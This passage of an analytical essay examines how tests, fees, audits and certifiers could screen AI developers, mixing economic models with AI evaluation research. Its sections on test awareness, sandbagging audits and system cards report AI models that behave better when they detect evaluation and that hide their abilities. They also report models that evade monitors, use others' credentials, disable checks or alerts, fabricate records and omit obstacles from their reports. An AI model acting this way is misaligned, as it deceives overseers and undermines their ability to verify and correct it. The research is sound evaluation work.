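The share of deceptive beliefs is 25% if the two are unrelated, about 10% if their correlation is 0.8, and zero if it is perfect. When the two were unrelated, selection raised this share to an average of 35% over 50 runs, because it favoured any belief with a good signal. No deceptive beliefs remained when the correlation was perfect.

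The strength of selection, meaning how heavily reproduction depended on test scores, had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21% across the range Eicher tried. In this model, at least, giving test scores more weight does not make up for a test that measures the wrong thing.

Another version draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. On average, the deceptive beliefs have as strong a signal as the benign ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the 32% also includes harmful beliefs from the other clusters that have good signals. But some increase would still be expected, since the test removes neutral beliefs and cannot distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones.

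Eicher then let beliefs change at random between generations, as fine-tuning might change a real system. Under the strongest selection, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. The average true value fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as selection got stronger. Random changes gave selection more ways to improve the score, much as retraining does for a developer.

Improving the evaluator's ability to detect harmful beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Combining both measures with random changes worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising the true value without significantly changing scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear which combination was responsible. The simulated beliefs also act independently, and the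 model has no entry costs or systems that reason about tests. The model shows how selection could favour deception but does not estimate how often it has.

### Measured awareness of tests

Experiments on real systems suggest that test awareness already affects results. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers taught the models principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that other researchers had built independently of the training, covering more than 180 situations.

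After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models might have become more honest, or they might have become better at noticing tests. To test the effect of this awareness, the researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in an evaluation, and less common when they added such remarks. The training had also made the models more aware of evaluations, so awareness could explain part of the improvement.

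In conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, the same kind of training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing this directly with the other results, because the researchers measured it differently. If awareness of being tested had exaggerated the larger improvement, we would expect a smaller one in realistic conversations. But the improvement may also be smaller because everyday deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, has different causes and is harder to remove.

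Training meant only to improve the models' abilities also made them more aware of evaluations, so developers can't avoid the problem just by keeping safety tests out of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, but that researchers can still study it directly in current models.

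Awareness of being tested does not always make a system look better than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of a safety test for whether models respect warnings. They compared six models' test results with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases from real use.

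The models' success depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

In a costly test, a careful developer could lose its entry cost because its system misunderstood the question. The developer could prevent this by teaching the system what the test measures. The system's score would then rise even if its behaviour in real use stayed the same. This would be gaming the test, even though the developer has nothing to hide.

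### The newest assessments

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that actively look for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at recognising tests, so a simulation that was realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next.

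OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations to reduce the cues that a model is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how researchers take the beginning of a past conversation, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI reports that this seems to make models considerably less aware of being tested. The method works best for problems that are fairly common in present use. If 10,000 replayed conversations contain no instance of a dangerous behaviour, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 per million conversations. The model can also still notice inconsistencies when the replay uses simulated tools.

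The results in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models' tests, are hard to interpret. According to the highlights Mowshowitz relays from the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz argues that developers are losing ground when scores stay the same, because evaluations become more misleading over time. This follows if evaluation awareness raises scores, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it can also lower them. The card's highlights therefore do not show whether the newer model is better or worse aligned.

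Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". This rating is the company's overall judgement, which it explains in a separate risk report, so a regulator could not check it against a pass mark.

Outside assessors may get access to evidence that a behavioural test lacks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

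- training did not reward attempts to subvert the developer's control
- demanding tests do not provoke such attempts
- models have made no such attempts during internal use
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind them

Only the second claim is about behaviour under test. For the others, Apollo can draw on training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. In Santos-Grueiro's terms, this lets the evaluator observe more, so Apollo may be able to distinguish two systems that look alike in a test.

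The publication terms limit what outsiders will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The commentary describes the agreements as welcome but argues that they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

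### What behavioural tests still catch

Santos-Grueiro does not claim that behavioural tests are useless, and many failures can be found without sophisticated ones. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. In another case, a user asked an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it thought the request covered them too. A system that behaves like this may have no hidden aims and may not be trying to look good in a test.

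How much it should reassure an evaluator that a test catches untrustworthy systems depends on which ones it misses. Suppose 1,000 systems take a test: 100 are trustworthy, 800 misbehave openly and 100 behave well whenever they recognise a test. If 90 of the trustworthy systems pass, along with 40 of those that misbehave openly and all 100 that recognise the test, a pass raises the evaluator's confidence that a system is trustworthy from 10% to 39%. If the test caught every system that misbehaves openly and the other results stayed the same, a pass would raise that confidence only to 47%. To be more confident than that, the evaluator needs evidence that separates the trustworthy systems from those that recognise the test.

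### Blind audits and evidence from inside a system

That evidence might come from a system's internal workings. Two systems can give the same answer through different internal computations, and an evaluator who observes those computations may be able to tell the systems apart. Santos-Grueiro regards this as the most natural way around the theorem but does not claim that present methods are good enough. Researchers could test those methods by planting flaws in some systems and checking whether auditors find them.

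In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a system conceals what it can do. A red team prepared five language models. Two deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and the other three performed normally. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. To make this harder, the red team gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

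The blue team first spent up to 160 hours of staff time reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified one model correctly, but missed one of the sandbaggers and labelled all three normal models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model normal.

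Internal evidence was more useful than behaviour alone. The red team could defeat purely behavioural methods by training a sandbagger to imitate a weaker model. The blue team used probes, simple statistical tools that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and these correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. The probes helped narrow the possibilities, but the harmless quirks also set them off, and the blue team had trouble judging when to trust the results.

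Training was the most effective method. After training on one correct answer to a question from the relevant test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. This supports Hubinger's view that training makes capability tests hard to fake. But some normal models also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore found concealed ability easier to restore than to detect. An auditor who suspects concealed aims has no equivalent remedy, because training a system to behave well does not reveal what it would otherwise have done.

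Developers can also undermine internal evidence by training against it. If they penalise a system whenever a probe or monitor raises an alarm, the system may learn to avoid the alarm without changing its aims, just as it may learn to pass a behavioural test. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid training practices that make a model's written reasoning less revealing. An evaluator who relies on internal evidence would need to know whether the developer followed that advice.

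Planting flaws also gives evaluators systems they know to be untrustworthy, which they need to estimate a false pass rate. But a reliable estimate takes many more such systems than a single exercise provides. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in the first phase, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from an easier practice round, and a single blue team are too few for any such estimate.

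Even a large exercise would measure the error rate only for the kinds of flaws that someone had planted. Accidental flaws may be easier to find, because a system that works out its own strategy might reveal that strategy in its chain of thought. They could also be harder to remove if they come from the system's own goals. The estimate would be most useful against a developer that deliberately trains its system to fool evaluators, as the red team did. It would be less useful for a well-meaning developer that hasn't noticed its system's flaws, and an entry cost cannot deter such a developer.

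## How the design of a test changes who passes

Both types of developer pay the same fee, so a fee cannot separate them once gaming the test gives the careless developer the higher expected return. The evaluator can also decide how many tests a system must pass, how high to set the pass mark, whether developers know the questions in advance, and who profits from the results. These choices affect the two types differently, so they can make it possible to separate the types again.

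### Requiring more than one pass

In the worked example, gaming raised the careless developer's chance of passing to 70%, compared with 90% for the careful developer. Approval is worth 150 to the careless developer and 100 to the careful one. Now suppose approval requires several passes, the results are independent, and developers pay a single fee in advance.

| Passes required | Careful developer's expected return | Careless developer's expected return | Fees that separate them | Trustworthy systems rejected |
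|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 105 | None | 10% |
| 2 | 81 | 73.5 | 73.5 to 81 | 19% |
| 3 | 72.9 | 51.45 | 51.45 to 72.9 | 27% |
| 6 | 53.1 | 17.6 | 17.6 to 53.1 | 47% |

As before, the careful developer must be more than 1.5 times as likely as a less careful one to win approval. It is only 1.29 times as likely to pass one test, but 1.65 times as likely to pass two and 2.13 times as likely to pass all three. Each extra test also makes a trustworthy system more likely to be rejected. A third test may still be worthwhile for careful developers because it allows a lower fee. At the lowest fee that works, they expect to gain 7.5 with two tests and 21.45 with three.

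If the regulator charged for the second test only after a developer passed the first, the careless developer would avoid the second fee more often than the careful one. It would enter at any fee below about 43.2 per test, while the careful developer would enter only below 42.6, so any fee that kept out the careless developer would also keep out the careful one.

These gains disappear if a system that games one test can game them all. Suppose 70% of careless developers' systems recognise tests in general and pass every one. The careless developer's expected return stays at 105 however many tests there are. If the careful developer's systems still fail each test independently by mistake, its return falls to 81 with two tests and 72.9 with three, so adding tests makes the problem worse. For two tests to separate the developers, the second has to catch more than 23% of the untrustworthy systems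 that passed the first.

Kovařík and colleagues give an example of how much the results depend on whether a system can tell tests from real tasks. A misaligned system that misbehaved on 1% of all tasks at random would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 1,000 tests, but if it could recognize the tests and behave well on them, it would pass them all.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider a system that can tell only some tests from real tasks. They find that the value of extra tests then depends on whether the clues appear in tests or in real tasks. If most tests contain proof that they are tests, and real tasks almost never contain proof either way, a misaligned system that sees no proof has reason to think the task is real and may misbehave. Some of those tasks will be tests, so running more tests can catch it. If real tasks often contain proof that they are real, the system can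 wait for that proof before misbehaving, as in Chen and colleagues' model, and extra tests may reveal nothing.

An evaluator could make shared errors less likely by following an automated set of questions with an attack by human specialists. But requiring a system to pass different tests creates a checklist, to which Singh and colleagues' convexity theorem applies.

### Abilities that systems can hide but not fake

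An evaluator can also look for results that some systems cannot produce at all. A system can hide its ability to break into a computer network, but it can't demonstrate that ability without having it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use this asymmetry to work out when capability tests can help an evaluator deal with misalignment.

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a designer publishes a schedule that sets what a system may do after each possible test score, and the system takes the schedule into account when it decides how well to perform. They compare the schedule to AI companies' safety policies, which tie the release of a model to its results on capability tests. A system does not need to understand the schedule to respond to it, because repeated training and selection could favour systems whose scores get them more freedom.

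Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. The right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the agent knows it. The agent wants to spend a fixed sum more than the right amount, and this sum is its bias. The company can only set a spending limit.

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the best limit for an agent with a known bias is the lower of two amounts: $1,000 minus the bias, and the most the agent can spend. If the bias is $400, for example, the best limit is $600. This limit affects every order that should cost between $200 and $1,000, and those orders should cost $600 on average.

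Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of agent. The less capable kind can handle orders of up to $800, and the more capable kind can handle any order. The company does not know which kind it has.

| Case | Agent | Bias | Best limit if the company knew the kind | Best limit when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable agents are less biased | Less capable | $400 | $600 | $600 |
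| | More capable | $100 | $900 | $900 |
| More capable agents are more biased | Less capable | $100 | $800 | About $710 |
| | More capable | $400 | $600 | About $710 |

In the first case, the company can offer the $900 limit to any agent that proves it can handle the largest orders. Both agents want the higher limit, so the more capable one takes the test, but the less capable one cannot pass. The company does as well as if it knew each agent's bias, even though it tests only capability.

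In the second case, the company wants to give the more capable agent the lower limit. But that agent can deliberately do badly on the test and get the $800 limit meant for the less capable one. The company cannot do better than a single limit of about $710 for both, so the test is useless. If it set limits of $800 and $600 anyway, both agents would get $800, and the average squared error in spending, the model's measure of harm, would be about 5% higher than with the single limit.

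Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. They also consider cases where bias is highest at intermediate levels of capability. In those cases, the best schedule gives a range of systems the same permissions but gives more freedom to the most capable ones, which can prove they are outside that range.

The designer therefore needs to know how bias changes with capability before using the test, but the model does not specify whether bias rises or falls as capability increases. If more capable systems are also better at serving their own aims, the less favourable case may apply.

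An evaluator could do better in that case by making abilities harder to hide, for instance with the kind of training that restored concealed abilities in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. If this worked reliably, the company could enforce the limits of $800 and $600. However, Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that some models can resist training with rewards by never trying the behaviour it is meant to bring out.

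A designer can also use several AI systems and reward each partly for the accuracy of its reports about the others. Bergemann and colleagues show that this method can produce any behaviour the designer wants if different types of system hold different beliefs about the others and rewards can be as large as necessary. They present this result as a theoretical benchmark. They show only that the desired behaviour is one possible equilibrium, and they leave the problem of preventing collusion to later work.

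### Raising the pass mark when developers can falsify results

Developers often supply the evidence for a test and can alter it. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study an evaluator who wants to approve only applicants that meet a certain standard, when applicants can secretly falsify the test's inputs at a cost. They find that the best test sets a stricter standard than the evaluator wants, so applicants that meet the evaluator's actual standard have to falsify their inputs to pass. They call this "productive falsification".

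Suppose a regulator wants to approve systems with a true safety score of at least 60. Approval is worth 20 units to every developer, and adding a point to the score by falsifying evidence costs 1 unit. If the pass mark is 60, developers whose systems have true scores between 40 and 60 gain by falsifying enough evidence to pass. If the mark is 80, only those with true scores between 60 and 80 do. The higher mark therefore gives the regulator almost exactly the decisions it wants, although every system with a true score between 60 and 80 passes on false evidence.

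Sometimes the pass mark cannot go that high. Suppose the scale ends at 75 and the regulator sets the pass mark there. A developer whose system scores 58 could spend 17 on falsification, receive an approval worth 20 and gain 3. The regulator can remove this incentive by approving 15% of systems that report a score of 58, because reporting honestly is then also worth 3. Under this rule, the chance of approval rises from zero at a score of 55 to just under 25% at a score just below 60. The regulator approves a few systems it would rather reject, but without the rule the developers of all the systems in this range would falsify their scores and pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta's best test also gives applicants below the standard some chance of approval for this reason.

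This test may be expensive for the applicants that deserve to pass. In the example, a developer whose system scores 60 has to spend 15 on falsification to get an approval worth 20. A discussion-paper version of *Test Design under Falsification* notes that these costs can be large and may make the test harmful to society. The best test that nobody has a reason to falsify is better for applicants but worse for the evaluator.

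Grades can discourage falsification too. In an earlier version of the model, Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Test Design Under Falsification*, the best test has one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades. Falsification gets an applicant a better grade but makes that grade less meaningful, so the evaluator gives it less weight. Good applicants never fail and bad ones sometimes pass, but the evaluator keeps at least half the value it would get from knowing which applicants are good. If the evaluator can also detect some falsification, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that it can use the same effect to add an implicit penalty for cheating, which requires more grades than pass and fail.

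The right pass mark depends on what falsification costs and what approval is worth. If approval were worth 30 to a careless developer, as in the worked example's ratio of 1.5, the developer could profitably falsify any score above 50 to reach a pass mark of 80. Raising the mark to 90 would exclude careless developers' systems that score below 60, but also careful developers' systems that score between 60 and 70. Differences in developers' ability to game the test would cause a similar problem, as in Frankel and Kartik's account of muddled information.

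### Private and random questions

An evaluator can try to keep developers from knowing what to prepare for, instead of making falsification more expensive. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. They prove that no fixed, published test can then guarantee the best outcome, because a developer does best by training only for the tasks on the test.

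Suppose society cares equally about ten tasks and the evaluator has tests for four of them. If it publishes the four, the developer will concentrate on those. If it keeps them secret and grades the system on one chosen at random, a developer who thinks any of the ten could come up will train for all ten. The system will then also perform well on the six tasks the evaluator has no tests for.

How well a test works depends on which tasks the developer expects it to include. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most proportional to the difference between how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear and how much that task matters. If the evaluator can test only four of ten tasks and the developer correctly guesses which four, the developer has no reason to prepare for the other six.

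Secrecy can also discourage the developer from training at all. Suppose that doing well on the chosen task is worth 50 to the developer, and that it can do well only on tasks it has trained for. Training for a task is worth 12.5 if the developer knows the four candidates, but only 5 if it considers all ten equally likely. If training costs 3 per task, secrecy leads the developer to train for all ten tasks instead of four. If training costs 6 per task, secrecy leads it to train for none instead of four. Secrecy cannot discourage training in this way in Truong and colleagues' model, where the developer cares only about its score and training has no separate cost.

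#### Leakage over repeated tests

A test with one random question is also a noisy measure. Using four times as many questions roughly halves the random error in the score, but it also reveals more about what the evaluator tends to ask. If the evaluator publishes the tasks after each round, the developer gradually learns which ones to expect. In Truong and colleagues' main result on repetition, the limit on society's loss after t rounds of k questions is proportional to

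kt / (kt + F),

where F is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and four questions per round, this fraction is 9% after ten rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 questions per round, it reaches 44% after only ten.

A developer's growing knowledge of the test does less harm if the evaluator keeps moving its mix of questions towards what society cares about. The evaluator can find gaps in the mix through, for example, users' complaints or audits of what the test covers. Correcting the mix faster also lets the evaluator ask more questions. If F is 400 and scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across tasks, Truong and colleagues' rule of thumb gives about three questions per round when the evaluator replaces 10% of the mix each time, and about five when it replaces 20%.

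Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They used the answers to estimate which of eight skills each question requires, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, which drew on four of the skills. With a published test, the developer neglected the other four skills. With a random private test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. Over 200 rounds, the gap between the developer's performance and what society wanted widened if the evaluator never corrected its mix of tasks. If the evaluator did correct it, the gap grew at first and then shrank.

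The simulation supports the reasoning but does not show how real companies would respond. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among skills, and Truong and colleagues note that real developers' beliefs about a test may be hard to measure. Evaluators may also struggle to add questions quickly enough, since HELM, a widely used collection of AI tests, gained only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

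In the worked example, keeping the test questions secret helps if it makes gaming the test less successful. If secrecy cuts the careless developer's chance of passing from 70% to 50%, that developer's expected return falls to 75, and any fee between 75 and 90 will separate the two types. If leaks push that chance above 60%, no fee will separate them. Secrecy is less useful against a system that behaves well whenever it notices a test, because such a system may not need to know the questions in advance.

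### Certifiers that profit from approval

The evaluators discussed so far wanted accurate results, but a private company that sells certificates may be more interested in revenue. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a seller to Spence's hiring model. In the model, a school chooses its fee and how much its grades reveal about students' effort, and employers hire only people who have attended a school.

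The same reasoning applies to a company that is the only certifier of AI systems. Suppose customers buy only certified systems, and would pay 200 for one they know is trustworthy and 100 for one they know is not. Half of all developers are careful. The certifier makes the most money by giving every developer the same certificate and charging 150 for it, the full amount customers will pay for a certified system of average quality. A demanding test would force developers to spend money on passing, leaving less for the certifier to collect.

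The result is different if untrustworthy systems do so much harm that customers would not accept them even for free. The certifier then charges 200 and only careful developers pay, so the certificate is informative even though the test is not. At a fee of 150, a careless developer could gain 50 by posing as a careful one, so passing the test would have to cost that developer at least 50. At a fee of 199, a cost of 1 would be enough. The required cost approaches zero as the fee approaches the full value of approval.

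Here, an entry cost alone separates careful developers from careless ones, but it would not if a certificate were worth more to the careless ones, as approval is in the worked example.

Competition between certifiers tends to make tests more informative. A certifier can attract careful developers from its rivals by offering a test that distinguishes them from careless ones, and with enough competition, fees fall to zero. Camboni and colleagues find that the most robust outcome is full separation of the two types. If customers pay 200 for a careful developer's system and 100 for a careless one's, as in the earlier safety-test example, careful developers end up with 150 and careless ones with 100, an average of 125. The average amount available with a single certifier was 150, so under competition the effort to pass tests uses up 25 per developer on average.

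Camboni and colleagues count this effort as waste because in their model education does not make workers more productive. A test that led developers to make their systems safer would be a better use of money. They also identify one case where competition may be more efficient even if the effort is wasted. A sole certifier whose customers are short of cash might lower its fee so far that careless developers can join, and competing certifiers might then be better at keeping them out.

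Customers in the model can tell a strict test from a lax one. If few customers could, as in *AI as a Credence Good*, competition might not improve the tests. How much evaluators' pay affects their reports is an empirical question, which economists have studied by changing how auditors are paid.

### Requirements that are too weak

A public regulator with no financial interest in the results may still choose a requirement that makes products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can make the product safer, but each extra unit of safety a company adds costs it more than the last. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

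In their numerical example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the companies have equal costs and split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it reaches without regulation. The general-purpose company can then stop investing in safety and leave all of the investment to the specialist. The specialist still makes a tiny profit by complying, so it raises the product's safety to exactly 0.49.

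The general-purpose company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing. With these costs and an equal split of revenue, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist makes the product less safe.

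Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the general-purpose company must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, the product becomes twice as safe as without regulation and each company's profit rises to 0.25. They could not achieve this through an informal agreement, because once the general-purpose company had invested its share, the specialist would make more money by stopping at 0.75. The regulation acts as a commitment device by letting each company rely on the other to do its part.

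The model has no untrustworthy developers to screen out, and its regulator can measure safety perfectly, so the model is about how a requirement changes companies' conduct. A regulator that tests only finished products may see them all pass without realising that they have become less safe.

### Keeping to the announced rule

Evaluators also need to commit to acting on the test results. Suppose a regulator requires two passes and charges a fee of 78, so that only careful developers apply. The regulator then knows that every applicant's system is trustworthy, including the 19% that fail. It might be tempted to approve those too, or to save money by not running the tests. But if careless developers expected this, they would pay the 78 for an approval worth 150. The fee keeps careless developers out only if they believe the regulator will reject systems that fail, even when it has good reason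 to trust those systems.

If the regulator cannot commit to rejecting developers that fail, it will reject them only when it believes enough of them are untrustworthy. The threat of rejection is then credible only if some careless developers apply, so the test can't perfectly separate trustworthy developers from careless ones. Bergemann and colleagues' permission schedules also require commitment. In the first spending example, an agent that proves it can handle large orders must be sure the company will not respond by tightening its limit.

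*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) examines commitment in a test that continues over time. An employer keeps a worker on costly probation and decides at each moment whether to hire, fire or keep testing. A bad worker can see which test the employer has chosen and can make an effort to imitate a good one. To discourage this, the employer has to limit how intensively it tests.

An employer that cannot commit generally uses tests that can lead either to immediate hiring if the worker passes or to immediate dismissal if the worker fails, but not both. An employer that can commit keeps the same test throughout probation, even when it is almost certain of the worker's type. For AI, this would mean continuing to apply the same test to a developer with a long record of good results, whereas an evaluator that had not committed might switch to a different one.

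The table compares the main choices open to an evaluator.

| Design choice | When it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | Careful developers have a higher expected return from the test than careless ones | If careless developers expect more, careful ones drop out first |
| Greater difficulty | Falsifying a pass costs developers of untrustworthy systems more than approval is worth to them | Developers with more to gain or a talent for gaming still pass, while careful ones bear extra costs |
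| Repetition | The tests make largely unrelated errors, and the evaluator keeps to its rule | Systems that game one test game them all, and more trustworthy systems fail by mistake |
| Secrecy | Developers cannot predict the questions and think that anything important might come up | Developers learn what to expect over repeated rounds, and outsiders cannot easily check the test |
| Evaluator's pay | The evaluator earns more from distinguishing developers than from approving everyone | A sole certifier sells the same certificate to all, or customers cannot tell strict tests from lax ones |

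## What costly tests and commitments have revealed in practice

It is hard to check whether costly tests of AI developers work as economic models predict, because there are few developers and nobody can yet establish which of them have trustworthy systems. Economists have had better opportunities to check these predictions in other fields, where they could later measure how much a factory polluted or how poor an applicant was.

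### Certificates that untrustworthy websites bought

In the early 2000s, a website could buy a seal from a certifier such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors that it would respect their privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them. Edelman measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each program on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board.

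His sample was about half a million of the most visited sites. It included members of TRUSTe and of a rival programme, BBBOnLine.

| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

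Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, but 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when he controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

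TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, but Edelman points out that a certifier earned a fee only when it approved a site. Because sites paid for approval rather than for applying, a site that TRUSTe rejected had little to lose by trying. TRUSTe also had a reason to approve applicants. It relied mainly on sites' own accounts of their practices and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a member to change anything as a result.

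BBBOnLine's top fee was similar, at $7,000, but it vetted applicants more closely. A site had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Edelman found no significant tendency for worse sites to hold this seal. Only three of the 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven if they had been like other sites. That gap is too small to prove that the seal was informative, and among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that members were less trustworthy than other sites. The vetting was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

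TRUSTe's members became less trustworthy as a group as its membership grew. Judged by their later behaviour, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that users were slow to notice the change, so later members profited from the reputation that early members had given the seal. A certificate for AI developers could lose its value in the same way if the first companies to hold it were unusually careful.

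TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. This is compatible with Edelman's results because he and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid it to bundle spyware with its programs, so a site could obey the rules and still harm its visitors. Customers might similarly take an AI certificate as proof of general safety when the test covered only a few dangers.

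Edelman compared sites that had chosen to seek a seal with sites that had not, so his study can't show which part of BBBOnLine's vetting made the difference. The study also relied on information that the certifiers lacked. Nobody has an equivalent of SiteAdvisor for the values of AI systems, and without one, a certifier's members could get steadily worse before anyone noticed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

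Like TRUSTe, many auditors depend for their income on those they judge. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants there with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. The average price of an audit was 24,000 rupees (about $480), well below the researchers' estimate of what it cost to measure a typical plant's pollution. This gap suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

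The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid the more accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, the engineers found that 44% of readings were above the legal limit, while the auditors reported only about 16%. Only about two-thirds of the readings that auditors reported as legal were therefore legal. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, so about 92% of reports of compliance were correct. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the terms on which auditors worked and did not depend on finding more honest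 auditors.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. Its penalties were a real threat, since about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity supply at least once as a punishment in the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. False reporting also continued. For one air pollutant, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

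The study gives AI regulators good reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. It is less helpful for judging whether the auditors would find the truth. The engineers could repeat a reading with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, and a large disagreement pointed to a false report. But two honest teams of AI auditors might agree because the same system had fooled both. Random assignment may also be less effective when few organisations can audit a frontier system, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year.

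One weakness of the Gujarat system was that plants knew in advance when an auditor would visit, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. The engineers' unannounced visits made this less useful. Disguised tests similarly make it less useful for an AI system to behave well only when it expects to be watched.

### A small cost of applying

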